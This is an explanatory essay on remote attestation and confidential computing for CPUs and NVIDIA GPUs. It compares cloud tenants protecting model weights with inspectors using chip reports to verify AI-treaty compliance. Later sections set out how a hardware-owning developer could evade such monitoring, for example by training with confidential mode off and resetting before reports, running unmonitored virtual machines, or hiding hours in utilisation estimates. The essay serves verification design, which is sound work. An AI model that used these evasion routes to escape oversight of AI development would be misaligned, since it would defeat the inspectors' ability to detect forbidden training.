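# Attestation for confidentiality and attestation for verification: what changes when the party proving compliance owns the hardware

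## What attestation proves, and who has to trust whom

Remote attestation lets a computer show someone at a distance what software it has started. A component of the machine, usually part of the processor, records the software as it loads, signs the record with a secret key and sends it out. The signed record is called an attestation report, and whoever acts on it is called the relying party. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give two example uses in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a general description published by the Internet Engineering Task Force. A bank's system might refuse to deal with a machine that is not in a known good state, and a healthcare system might refuse to send such a machine patient records. Birkholz and colleagues add that the state need only be good "for some value of 'good'", so someone has to choose what counts as good.

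The main commercial use of attestation is in cloud computing, where a customer rents time on someone else's computer and would like proof that the people who run it cannot see or alter the work. This is called confidentiality attestation. Researchers in AI governance have since proposed using the same technology for verification attestation, in which an AI developer that owns its data centre would use reports from its own chips to show a regulator or treaty body what it ran there. In both uses the relying party is wary of the owner, meaning whoever physically holds and administers the machines. But a cloud provider only supplies the machines, whereas the AI developer also wrote the software, chose the data and may want to lie about both.

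"Attestation" also has a looser sense. The American research institute RAND's guide page *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* applies the word to documentary assurances about a model's performance or fairness, which a chip's signature does not provide.

### How a chip makes a report and a customer checks it

A cloud server normally runs several virtual machines, each a software imitation of a computer with its own operating system. A control program called the hypervisor manages their memory and can therefore read it, as can an administrator who controls the hypervisor. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that removes this access by isolating a program and its memory from the rest of the machine, including its administrator. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that processors commonly do this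 by encrypting data before sending it to the separate memory chips, with keys that no software can read. The hypervisor still allocates memory and can observe which parts the program uses and when, but it can read only encrypted data.

Early TEEs had little memory and needed specially written programs. A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual machine inside a TEE, so a customer can run ordinary software there. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. According to Intel's white paper on TDX, such a machine must trust the processor, a module that manages the confidential machines, some authenticated start-up code and a small program that signs reports. Intel supplies all of these. The machine does not need to trust the administrator, the hypervisor, the start-up firmware or attached devices.

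Suppose a hospital rents a confidential virtual machine to analyse patient records. Long before, in the factory, the maker of the machine's chip put a unique secret key into it. The chip or its maker uses that key to certify a second key, the attestation key, which signs the reports. The maker also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to get a secret key into a chip. The maker can generate the key outside the chip and copy it in, but then someone must guard it on the way. Or the device can generate its own key, so that the secret never leaves it, but then the maker must make sure it certifies the device's public key and not one substituted by an attacker.

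When the machine starts, each stage of the software measures the next before handing over control. Measuring software means computing its hash, a short number that changes completely if a single byte of the software changes. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, which then measures the core of the operating system. A stage does not measure itself, because a corrupt stage could record a false hash. Nothing measures the lowest stage, so the relying party has to trust its maker.

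The chip keeps the running result in a protected register. In the usual scheme, if the register holds r and the next component is c, the new value is H(r ‖ H(c)), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Software that loads later can add to this record but cannot restore an earlier value. The register's final value is the measurement.

Measurement does not by itself stop software from running. Secure boot, a related feature, does. The chip checks the maker's signature on each piece of system software and refuses to run anything unsigned. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in the student research paper *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, points out that secure boot needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite, so the device holds no secret, whereas attestation must keep a private key secret, because anyone who extracts it can forge reports.

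Before the hospital sends any records, it sends the machine a nonce, a long random number it has never used before. Software inside the confidential virtual machine requests a report containing the nonce from the processor's TDX module. According to enclaive, a vendor of confidential-computing software, the report then goes to the quoting enclave, Intel's signing program, which checks that the report came from a legitimate platform and then signs it with the attestation key.

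The hospital uses the nonce, rather than a clock, to check that the signature is recent. Birkholz and colleagues note that in many TEEs the only available clock lies outside the protected part, so the TEE cannot rely on it. If the signed reply contains the nonce, the hospital knows that the chip signed after the hospital asked, but not when the chip took the measurement, which may date from a start-up weeks earlier.

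The hospital now checks the signature and follows the chain of certificates up to Intel's own. It also needs current information about the chip's standing, which Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* lists as data on the platform's security version, the identity of the quoting enclave, and lists of revoked certificates. A genuine chip with outdated firmware can therefore fail if the hospital's policy is strict. The hospital then compares the reported measurement with the reference value, which is the measurement it expects. Intel describes this as a matter of policy, with the customer setting rules for which values to accept. Intel's *Trust Domain at Runtime* adds that any party can verify such a report, so the hospital could use an outside service. If the virtual machine uses a graphics processor (GPU), that chip has its own key and its own report, and the hospital needs both reports.

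The hospital releases the key that decrypts its records only when the checks succeed. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, wants decryption to depend on attestation in this way, but warns that mature software for it is lacking and that confidential computing alone is not enough to secure an entire system.

The hospital has learned that a particular chip loaded software with a particular hash and answered after the question was asked. It has not learned whether the software deserves trust. Gloria Z gives the example of a program that sends all its data to another server, which destroys confidentiality even though the hardware's encryption works as designed.

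### The four roles

Birkholz and colleagues distinguish more parties, but four are enough to compare the cases: the party that writes the code, the one that owns the machine, the one that relies on the report, and the one that vouches for the chip. The last row of the table also shows who might want to cheat.

| | Hospital renting a cloud server | AI developer reporting a training run to an inspectorate |
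|---|---|---|
| Writes the code | The hospital or its software supplier | The AI developer |
| Owns the machine | The cloud provider | The AI developer |
| Relies on the report | The hospital | The inspectorate |
| Vouches for the chip | The chip's maker | The chip's maker |
| Might cheat | The provider's staff, or an intruder with their privileges | The AI developer itself, perhaps with its government's help |

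The hospital built or chose the software, so it knows what the measurement should be, and any other hash means something is wrong. The inspectorate receives a hash of software that the suspected party wrote, and must find out what the hash stands for. Gloria Z distinguishes checking trusted software in an untrusted place from checking untrusted software in an untrusted place. The second requires a review of the source code and proof that this code produces the program with that hash. The cleanest proof is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical program. Most software is not yet built this way, and AI developers have commercial reasons to keep their code closed.

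Owning hardware gives physical access to it, and commercial designs rely on the owner not to abuse that access. Gloria Z writes that these designs were originally meant to stop attacks through software, by an administrator with full privileges or by someone who has taken over the operating system. The ordinary defence against a technician who opens the server and attaches equipment to it is a locked cage and a camera, both run by the cloud provider. This is reasonable as long as the provider as a company wants to protect its customers and only an individual employee might not. When an AI developer under inspection owns the hardware, it also controls the cage and camera, so they don't protect the inspector against the developer itself.

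The designers of attestation considered some threats from a device's owner, though weaker ones than a hostile government with a laboratory. Birkholz and colleagues write that in many cases the owner must not be able to extract or change the device's keys, as with mobile phones and the devices people use to log in to websites. In another of their cases, a manufacturer wants to run a machine-learning model on devices it has sold without letting the customers see the model. They add that physical possession allows a number of attacks, so a relying party may trust a device on its own premises but not the same device on somebody else's.

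The maker's position also changes, although the table lists it the same way in both columns. Gloria Z notes that anyone who can certify keys in the maker's name can produce valid reports for any measurement without having a chip. A hospital can accept that risk, because Intel has little reason to want its records. Two rival states would find it much harder to accept, because the maker will usually be in one of them or in an ally's territory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), considers a case in which chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users all collude against the party that checks.

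Baker and colleagues call the party that claims to comply the "prover" and the party that checks the claim the "verifier". Engineers also use "verifier" for the software that examines an attestation report, which has a much narrower role. In the second column of the table, the prover is the developer (or, under a treaty, its government) and the verifier is the inspectorate.

### Six guarantees

When a relying party accepts a report, it may be counting on any of six things. Only some uses need all of them.

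- Genuine signer: a real chip from the named maker signed the report. This protects the relying party against an impostor, such as a program that imitates a protected machine and answers in its place.
- Correct measurement: the hash covers the software and settings that the machine in fact loaded. This protects the customer against an administrator or intruder who substitutes altered software, as long as no setting that changes the program's behaviour lies outside the hash.
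- Current report: the chip signed after the relying party asked. This protects the relying party against anyone who saves a favourable report and presents it again after the machine has changed.
- Identified machine: the report comes from one particular machine and not merely from some machine of the right make. A company uses this to keep strangers' laptops off its network, since a stranger's laptop may be perfectly healthy.
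- Secrecy of the data inside: nobody outside the TEE can read what the program is working on. This protects the customer against the owner, the owner's staff and other customers on the same server.
- Exclusivity: nothing else ran on the machine. Cloud customers have little use for this, because a provider makes its living by running other people's work on the same hardware; an inspector would want it as protection against the owner.

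### Secrets the owner already knows, and work the inspector cannot see

A hospital encrypts its records because the owner of the server must not read them. An AI developer owns the server as well as the model weights (the numbers that training produces), training data and code on it, so using a TEE to hide them from the developer protects no one. They need to be hidden from the inspector, who could pass them to a rival company or state.

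Baker and colleagues regard this as a condition of any agreement, because international verification has historically depended on methods that do not leak military or commercial secrets. They propose a less common mode of confidential computing, in which several parties contribute encrypted data to one program that they have all examined beforehand. The developer supplies its model, the inspector supplies its tests, and the program releases perhaps a single word, pass or fail, with a signature showing which program produced it.

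The inspector still needs to keep some things secret from the hardware's owner. If the developer could read the inspector's test questions, it could prepare a model that passes them and still breaks the rule. But a developer that cannot read the questions may worry that they extract more information than they should. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the output to a few bits and having the program let the inspector run the model but not read individual weights. Showing the developer the questions would also ease this worry, but it would make the test easier to cheat.

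Birkholz and colleagues point out that an attestation report itself reveals a great deal about the inside of a device, and that knowing a machine runs weak firmware helps an attacker choose targets. One existing remedy removes identifying details and proves only that the signer is one of a large set of genuine devices. This suits a phone user, but an inspector who has to count the machines in a data centre needs to know which machine signed each report, so protecting a device's privacy conflicts with identifying it.

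The inspector also has to establish a negative. The hospital only needs to know whether its own program ran properly, which it can check with one report about one virtual machine. The inspector needs to know whether the developer did anything besides what it declared. Gloria Z describes how, after one confidential virtual machine has produced a flawless report, the hypervisor can start a second one on the same server with a different model and no monitoring. Neither virtual machine can see into the other, because TEEs are designed to isolate them. The inspector may therefore receive only true reports and still not have a complete set.

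Gloria Z's calculation, which its author admits is rough, shows that accounting for 99 per cent of a large data centre's computing capacity may not be good enough. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations per second, the remaining one per cent of capacity is 10^17 operations per second. Hidden work at that rate would reach 10^24 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose governance fellowship supported the essay, uses 10^24 operations as the strict threshold in its proposed treaty.

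Asking every chip for a report would help, but a chip that answers correctly can restart with other software an hour later. Baker and colleagues list several ways to show that approved firmware stayed in place the whole time. The chip could carry a counter that nobody can turn back, which goes up whenever the chip runs without that firmware. The inspector could send challenges at random moments and demand a quick answer, or place electricity meters outside the chip. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public comment from a working group on confidential computing, proposes an open architecture for continuous attestation, so the commercial side has also begun to treat a single check as insufficient.

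Approved firmware could also issue a signed certificate for each job, but the owner might discard some of them. Baker and colleagues propose that the chip keep a protected count of the certificates it has issued, so that a missing one leaves a gap. They would also record on each certificate the computing time it covers. If a site has 10,000 chips that ran for thirty days without a break, the certificates should add up to 7.2 million chip-hours, and if they come to 7 million, the developer has to explain the difference. This check works only if the inspector knows independently how many chips there are and how long they ran. The scheme is only a proposed design, and it assumes that the owner cannot tamper with the firmware that does the counting.

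### Why an AI agreement would need this

Baker and colleagues start from a familiar arms control problem. A state that limits its own AI development while a rival does not may lose ground and still face much the same danger, because one careless developer anywhere could release a system that helps terrorists or escapes control. States may therefore agree to limits only if they can check each other. The rules could require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them widely, or to stop training models that fail. Under any such rule, an inspector needs to know which models, data and code a developer actually used before it can test them.

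The paper's scheme relies on confidential declarations, in which organisations that own or use very large numbers of AI chips would report what they own and what they do with it. "Large-scale" means thousands of high-end chips running for months, so a small project falls outside the scheme. The scheme counts chips rather than electricity, which has too many other uses, or algorithms and data, which take up so little physical space that they are easy to hide.

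Verification then requires showing that the declared uses comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. If both hold, all large-scale use complies, apart from one loophole that the paper acknowledges. A violation split between declared and undeclared use might stay below the threshold for each, so the paper suggests setting the thresholds lower.

Each half can fail in two ways. A declared use may be false, as when a developer reports training on one set of data but used another. Or the declaration may be accurate but the use forbidden, as when a company openly reports deploying a model that lacks the required approval. Undeclared work can run alongside declared jobs on chips the inspector knows about, or in a data centre the inspector has never heard of.

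Attestation helps most directly against false declarations, since a report can tie a result to the program and data that produced it. Whether an accurately declared use is permitted depends on the tests, and a chip can at most show that someone ran them faithfully. Exclusivity matters for detecting hidden work on known chips. Baker and colleagues conclude that a scheme is roughly as good as its weakest part. The inspector cannot make up for weakness in one place with strength in another, because a prover that wants to cheat will choose the route least likely to expose it.

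A secret data centre sends no reports, so other means are needed to show that none exists, such as tracking chips from the factory or gathering intelligence. Baker and colleagues see only one way for the chips themselves to help, which is to slow down or stop unless they regularly receive permission, so that hidden ones soon become useless. This mechanism would have to withstand an owner with years to work on defeating it, and Baker and colleagues call the technical challenges major. It would also give whoever grants permission the power to switch off another country's computers, so they point to proposals that would require several parties to approve any such step.

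## Renting confidential GPUs from a cloud provider

A company that has trained a valuable model often wants to run it on someone else's machines, perhaps because a cloud provider has spare GPUs or a customer wants the model in its own building. To run a model, a chip multiplies the user's input by the weights, and it needs both in readable form. Methods of computing on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic, in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), judge them too immature for large models. Whoever controls an ordinary server can therefore copy the weights out of its memory.

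The AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic distinguish the model owner, the user who supplies data, and the service provider that runs the machines. The model owner wants to keep its weights secret from the other two, and the user wants the same for prompts and answers. The provider benefits if it can show customers that it can read neither. In NVIDIA's post *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, the provider also has reason to distrust its tenants, whose programs might try to break into its systems. Below, the model owner is the tenant and relies on the attestation reports.

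### Confidential mode

A confidential virtual machine on its own protects data only in the main processor and its memory. A GPU has its own memory and connects to the processor over PCIe, which anyone who controls the server can access. Academic designs from 2018 and 2019 tried to extend the protection to GPUs, but NVIDIA's chips are proprietary, and one team could test its design only in emulation. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, identify NVIDIA's own system, introduced with its Hopper generation of GPUs, as the first commercial one. Gu's team, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, had to reconstruct much of NVIDIA's design by experiment because the company publishes only outlines.

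NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs introduced confidential mode, in which the GPU isolates its memory, encrypts its links and can report that it does so. The provider's hypervisor switches the mode on, but the change takes effect only when the GPU resets (Nertney, 2023, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*). During the reset, the GPU locks its memory until its firmware has wiped it, so a new user cannot read the previous user's data. The firmware then sets up a firewall between the GPU and the rest of the server. Confidential mode also closes the debugging port and turns off the performance counters, whose readings could reveal something about the work. A separate developer setting keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on. The GPU's attestation report shows which setting is active, and a tenant would want to refuse to load real weights under the developer setting.

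Gu and colleagues tested the firewall on an H100, a Hopper GPU, by reading every address in the 16-megabyte region through which a server normally sees the GPU's control settings. With confidential mode off, about 8 per cent of the addresses returned values. With it on, 99.78 per cent returned zero, but 1,042 addresses still returned values. NVIDIA does not document most of these settings, so the team could not tell whether those 1,042 matter and asked the company to explain them. The result fits NVIDIA's description of the firewall, but a tenant has to trust NVIDIA about the addresses that remain readable.

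### From start-up to the released key

The provider starts the confidential virtual machine and assigns one or more whole GPUs to it. When NVIDIA's driver loads inside the machine, it performs a Diffie-Hellman key exchange with firmware on the GPU. Each side sends the other a public value, and both use these to compute a shared secret that an eavesdropper who saw both values could not compute. They then derive separate keys from the secret for different kinds of traffic, 44 in all on the H100 that Gu and colleagues studied. The exchange gives the driver a private channel but doesn't prove what is at the other end, so the GPU's attestation report has to show that it is a genuine GPU in confidential mode.

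A GPU makes its report much as a processor does. According to Nertney, NVIDIA destroys every copy of the GPU's permanent private key except the one in the chip. At each full reset, the GPU computes its attestation key from a secret in its fuses and measurements of its firmware. Software inside the virtual machine, rather than the remote tenant, requests the report and compares its 64 measurement records with reference values from NVIDIA. The software uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, in case someone has tampered with the driver that supplies the other certificates, and checks with NVIDIA for revoked certificates. NVIDIA also offers a remote service that checks the report for the customer. A site with no outside connection can check the report locally, though Nertney warns that the site's information about revoked certificates may be out of date.

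The tenant chose the software in the virtual machine, so it knows which hash to expect in that machine's report. For the GPU report, the tenant relies on NVIDIA, which writes and signs all the firmware on the GPU, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service. A GPU report that passes therefore gives the tenant NVIDIA's assurance that a real GPU is in a state NVIDIA approves. It does not cover the tenant's model, which has not yet reached the GPU.

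A remote tenant still needs a reason to believe that the two reports describe the same system, because a good GPU report is worthless if the virtual machine is using a different GPU. The software in the virtual machine provides that link by requesting the GPU's report through its own driver. The processor's report includes a hash of this software, so the hash would change if the provider substituted a version without the GPU check. If the GPU passes, the user can set it to a ready state, which is required before it will run programs. The checks can also happen outside the virtual machine. In NVIDIA's design for cloud software, an agent inside the virtual machine gathers evidence and sends it to an external service. NVIDIA has also integrated its GPU attestation with Trustee, the attestation service of the Confidential Containers project, so that one policy can cover both chips, an approach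 it calls composite attestation.

Data now have to cross from the virtual machine to the GPU, which cannot read the machine's protected memory. They pass through ordinary shared memory called a bounce buffer. The virtual machine encrypts the data and puts them in the buffer, and the GPU copies them out and decrypts them in its own protected memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that the encryption also attaches a tag that exposes any alteration, and that both ends count messages so that a replayed one is rejected.

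Gu and colleagues examined six paths that carry data or commands. They found that on some of these paths the encryption covers the contents of commands but leaves much of the accompanying bookkeeping readable, so a hostile host could follow some of the GPU's activity and might interfere with the order of commands. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA and recommended that it encrypt the bookkeeping too. They found no way for the provider to read a tenant's weights, but they could not determine whether the most important path, which carries the user's own data and programs, is safe. They could see less of that path than of the others because NVIDIA keeps its software closed.

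The weights have waited in encrypted form all this time, and the provider may well hold the file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how the key reaches them:

1. The program in the virtual machine creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and opens a secure connection to a key service.
2. It sends the service an attestation report that contains the public key.
3. The service checks the report against its policy.
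4. If the report passes, the service encrypts the key to the weights with the public key from the report and sends it back.

The provider's network carries these messages, but only the virtual machine that made the report has the private key to open the last message. With a confidential GPU, the policy can require evidence from both chips before step 4. This rule matters more than the choice of software. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* gives Red Hat's product as one example and allows any other that produces the same evidence, enforces the same policy and keeps the same trust boundaries.

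Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend keeping secrets out of the program that loads the weights, so that the model owner, the provider and perhaps the users can all read its source code. With a reproducible build, they would not have to trust whoever compiles it. Users can protect their prompts much as the owner protects its weights. A user's software checks the attestation report and encrypts the prompt with the public key in the report, so the provider cannot read the prompt it passes along.

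### Several GPUs, and the cost of the encryption

Large models need more than one GPU, and the GPUs constantly exchange data over fast links called NVLink. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a Hopper mode that places all eight GPUs of a server in one confidential virtual machine and encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs, but not among the GPUs. Gu and colleagues, citing an NVIDIA presentation, attribute the lack of encryption between GPUs to performance. Blackwell, the next generation, also encrypts the links between GPUs, for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine. For the newer Vera Rubin generation, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a single protected domain that covers a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors. The tenant has to check every GPU it receives, since one unprotected device could expose its share of the weights.

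Blackwell can in principle do without bounce buffers, because its hardware can encrypt the PCIe link directly and read a confidential virtual machine's memory once the machine trusts it. The processor and software must also support this, and in early 2026 they did not yet do so fully. Gu and colleagues found from NVIDIA's driver notes that both generations still relied on bounce buffers, while Linux had only recently gained initial support for the direct method.

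A provider is more likely to offer confidential mode if it slows workloads only slightly. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads with and without it on one server with eight B200 GPUs. They work for Confidential.ai, which sells this kind of service, but the comparison is fair because they changed only the confidential settings between paired runs. Confidential mode reduced throughput by about 1 to 3 per cent for a well-configured model and by 30 to 40 per cent for some standard software without adjustment. The encryption slows communication but barely affects calculation. Each instruction sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. In a synthetic test with about 181 such instructions per step, the step took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode, but only 1.04 times as long when the software bundled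 the instructions.

Overhead was higher for training, at 10 to 13 per cent, because the eight GPUs spend more time exchanging encrypted data. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which a big training run also needs, or the time attestation takes.

### Why the provider cannot skip the check

A provider can still leave confidential mode off, load altered software into the virtual machine or ignore the request for a report. The key service then receives a bad report or none at all and does not release the key, so the provider cannot decrypt the weights. The tenant uses the attestation report only to decide when it is safe to release the key. Because withholding the key protects the weights, the tenant does not have to discover that the provider cheated, prove it to anyone or impose a penalty.

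This also means the tenant doesn't need to care about much of what happens afterwards. The provider can later switch the GPU out of confidential mode, but that requires a reset, and Nertney and Mandakolathur write that a reset destroys the keys that protected the GPU's memory. The weights are gone before the new setting takes effect. A regulator who wanted a continuous record of the GPU's work would have a gap in the evidence after the same switch.

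The argument holds only under certain conditions, and tenants might most easily get the location of the key service wrong. The convenient choice is the cloud provider's own key service, which may already support attestation reports. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this breaks the assurance, because the provider has physical and network access to the service and could bypass its policies. An intruder who took over the tenant's cloud account could also edit the policy and decrypt the weights. A tenant can instead run the key service on its own machine, but building it securely and checking attestation reports correctly are difficult. It can also run the service inside the protected environment, so that the key never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's security levels for model weights as effectively requiring this last arrangement for the most dangerous models.

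The policy also needs maintenance. If the tenant replaces a flawed loading program but forgets to remove the old version from the list of accepted hashes, an attacker can run the old version and get the key with a genuine report. Forged reports are worse, because a tenant that accepts one has handed over its weights and cannot get them back by revoking a certificate. The check also protects only the copy encrypted with that key, so a careless backup of the weights elsewhere defeats it. Even if the system works correctly, the provider can store the encrypted file and hope that a way to break the encryption appears later.

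All of this depends on the machine's owner lacking something it needs. An AI developer under inspection already has its weights, so a regulator who receives a bad report, or no report, has no key to withhold. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention a partial exception, in which a developer might keep the weights of models with dangerous capabilities inside protected environments from the start of training, so that even its own staff could not read them directly. But the developer would still decide whether to do so, and their paper leaves the design of such training out of scope.

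### What the vendors leave out, and why tenants accept it

NVIDIA's post on confidential AI factories lists several risks that its architecture does not cover. The tenant's program may have flaws that leak its data. The provider can refuse to run the work or stop it partway. Connections between applications and stored data need their own protection, and software-only isolation does not count. In their white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur also exclude what they call sophisticated physical attacks. Basic physical attacks are in scope, and one stated goal of the design is to stop equipment attached to the PCIe or memory connections from reading data.

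Gu and colleagues give an example of a sophisticated attack, opening a chip's package to probe its internal connections, and note that this is hard and likely to ruin the chip. The white paper does not say exactly where basic attacks end and sophisticated ones begin, and chip makers have since pointed to such exclusions when researchers reported physical attacks. In a passage that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, the Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body for this technology, aims only to reduce the owner's access to protected data until that route is not "economically or logically viable" for an attacker. That leaves room for an attacker willing to spend more than the data seem to be worth.

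A cloud tenant can often accept these exclusions. If the provider refuses to run the work, it loses the fee and the tenant can go elsewhere. The tenant largely controls the risk of flaws in the program, since it wrote or chose the software. The exclusion of physical attacks is harder to accept, because the tenant cannot see the machine. But the provider's locks and cameras guard against the most likely attacker, a rogue employee, and the provider itself would lose many customers if it stole from one.

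Cloud providers can also make contractual promises. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that Amazon designed its Nitro System so that its cloud staff have no access to customers' work, and that it repeats this promise in its service terms. Because outsiders find such promises hard to verify, the security firm NCC Group also reviewed the system. Amazon both runs the machines and stands behind the Nitro hardware that attests to their state, so its tenants have to trust only Amazon, while tenants using Intel and NVIDIA chips have to trust both chipmakers and the cloud provider. Amazon's tenants accept this because breaking their trust would put its business at risk.

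These reasons weaken as the provider gets smaller or more anonymous. In *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized AI with Confidential Computing*, Lee, António and Khan (2024) describe a network that lets anyone contribute machines, and observe that some participants may have no regulator or reputation to worry about. A model owner faces a similar problem when it installs its model in a customer's building, because the customer controls the room and might want a copy of the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that RAND's two highest security levels require protection against physical attack, so even a reputable provider's locked doors are not enough for the models most worth stealing.

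### The guarantees a tenant needs

Of the six guarantees, the tenant cannot do without secrecy of the data inside, because that is what it is paying for. It also needs a genuine signer and a correct measurement, because the key service releases the key based on both, and an error in either would give the key to the wrong program. The report needs to be current only when the tenant releases the key.

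The tenant needs to identify the machine only in a weak sense. Any genuine chip running the right software will do, provided that the key goes to the same virtual machine that made the report, which the temporary public key inside the report ensures. But a tenant that accepts the exclusion of physical attacks because the provider guards its buildings is assuming that the chip is in one of those buildings. A valid signature and a correct hash do not show where the chip is, so the tenant would have to match the chip's identity against a list from the provider, or trust the provider on this point too.

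The tenant can ignore exclusivity, the guarantee that the provider is running nothing else. Nertney describes a server with four GPUs on which the hypervisor changes each GPU's confidential setting as customers require. The GPU next to the tenant's may be idle, running a competitor's model, or doing work the provider would rather not disclose. None of this exposes the tenant's weights, and the provider would still be meeting its contract if the rest of its data centre were doing secret work.

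## GPU confidential mode as evidence to a regulator

Unlike a tenant, an inspectorate cannot ignore the rest of the data centre, because it wants to rule out secret work there. Suppose an AI developer owns 10,000 GPUs and must show that they ran only the work it declared, which was answering customers' questions with a model that had passed its safety tests. Both sides know how many GPUs there are and which building they are in. Data centres unknown to the inspectorate are a separate problem.

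The developer supplies the same evidence as a good cloud provider. Every signature is valid, and every hash matches software that the inspectorate has reviewed. The inspectorate knows what the developer's confidential virtual machines loaded at startup, but not what the GPUs did throughout the month.

### What a valid report leaves open

The developer already has its weights and can load them onto any of its GPUs, so it loses nothing by failing to send an attestation report unless the inspectorate notices and acts.

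The developer's own hypervisor also controls confidential mode. Leaving the mode requires a reset, but a developer that resets its own GPU loses only a copy of its own data. It could train a forbidden model overnight with the mode off, reset the GPU in the morning, start the approved software and answer the next request with a genuine report. That report would be current and correct but contain nothing about the overnight training. Baker and colleagues, discussing secure boot, count switching off an optional security feature as tampering. The same reasoning applies to confidential mode, which a developer can switch off without special equipment.

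The developer can evade monitoring without leaving confidential mode by starting the second, unmonitored virtual machine that Gloria Z describes and not forwarding its report. Confidential mode assigns whole GPUs to a virtual machine, so the second one would use GPUs that the first had left free, or the same GPUs at another time. Requesting a report directly from the GPU would not reveal the unmonitored work, because the report covers the GPU's firmware and settings but not the job it is running.

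Undeclared work could also take place inside the approved virtual machine. If the approved software can both run and train models, its hash is the same whichever it does. Baker and colleagues propose that the system software require a label for every job, stating whether it is training and where in memory the weights and data will be, and then check the label against the code and the data moving through the chip. This check is difficult because a developer could disguise trained weights as harmless output, so the software cannot assume that files leaving the cluster are what they appear to be. Baker and colleagues list this among the problems that still need research.

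### One per cent of 10,000 GPUs

The inspectorate will never account for every second of every GPU, so it needs to know how much unexplained time it can tolerate. Gloria Z calculates that one per cent of 10,000 GPUs, each running at 10^15 operations per second, would reach the proposed treaty's threshold of 10^24 operations in about 100 days (116 before rounding). The same calculation for other shares shows how small the tolerance has to be.

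| Share of capacity unaccounted for | The same share as GPUs running all the time | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 10,000 | 28 hours |
| 10 per cent | 1,000 | 12 days |
| 1 per cent | 100 | 116 days |
| 0.32 per cent | 32 | about a year |
| 0.1 per cent | 10 | about three years |

These times assume that the hidden GPUs run at full theoretical speed. According to Baker and colleagues, training commonly achieves around 50 per cent of that speed, which would stretch 116 days to about 230. A higher threshold would help the inspectorate more, because one per cent of the site would need more than three years to reach 10^25 operations even at full speed.

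*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes an argument in which the developer would have to keep a register of what its chips did, have the inspectorate check it, and then show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. A hidden run of 10^24 operations takes about 278,000 GPU-hours at full speed. The site has 7.2 million GPU-hours in a thirty-day month, so the register would have to account for more than 96 per cent of them to rule out such a run, and for a larger share if the run could continue for several months.

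The difficulty is converting a declared job into GPU-hours. Baker and colleagues propose dividing the job's declared operations by the product of the chip's peak operations per hour and the utilisation, the fraction of peak speed the job achieves. If the developer declares a training job of 10^25 operations and the inspectorate assumes a utilisation of 50 per cent, the job accounts for 5.56 million GPU-hours, or about 23 days of the whole site. If the job actually ran at 55 per cent, it took only 5.05 million GPU-hours. The remaining half-million, at the same utilisation, are enough for 10^24 hidden operations.

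The inspectorate can protect itself by assuming a high utilisation. But an honest developer with less skilled engineers would then be unable to explain its hours, and Baker and colleagues suggest offering such developers technical help, perhaps with payment. They also note that utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent depending on the job, hardware and software. A developer could also add work it never did to its register, and the inspectorate could look for this by rerunning samples of the declared jobs.

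### Reports at short intervals

The easiest remedy is to ask for reports more often, since the chips already support this. A fixed timetable helps little because the developer can restore the approved software before each deadline. Requests at random moments work much better, and few are needed. If one per cent of the site's GPU time goes to hidden work, a request to a random GPU at a random moment has a one per cent chance of landing on it. With ten such requests a day, the chance that all of them miss for 116 days is about one in 100,000. The odds are the same whether the developer uses 100 GPUs all the time or all 10,000 at the site for a quarter of an hour a day.

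This calculation assumes that a GPU doing hidden work cannot pass the test. To make that true, the inspectorate needs a list of the GPUs' identities and must ask for each GPU's report together with the report of the virtual machine it is serving. The approved software can link the two reports, as it does for a cloud tenant. A GPU serving the approved virtual machine cannot serve another one at the same time. The deadline must also be shorter than the time it takes to reset the GPU and start the approved software.

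The random request cannot distinguish cheating from a breakdown. At a site of this size, some GPUs will be broken or under repair at any moment, and their failure to answer looks the same as an owner's attempt to cheat. Baker and colleagues add that quick answers to random requests may be incompatible with an air gap, which keeps the most sensitive machines off outside networks. Even a correct answer doesn't show whether the approved software was running the declared model or training another one.

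### Counters, locks and limits on cables

Baker and colleagues propose a counter that advances whenever the chip runs without approved firmware. Because it would also count between reports, a night of secret training on unapproved firmware would leave a permanent record. The chip could keep the count by burning fuses one at a time, and the inspectorate would read the total in a signed message containing a nonce.

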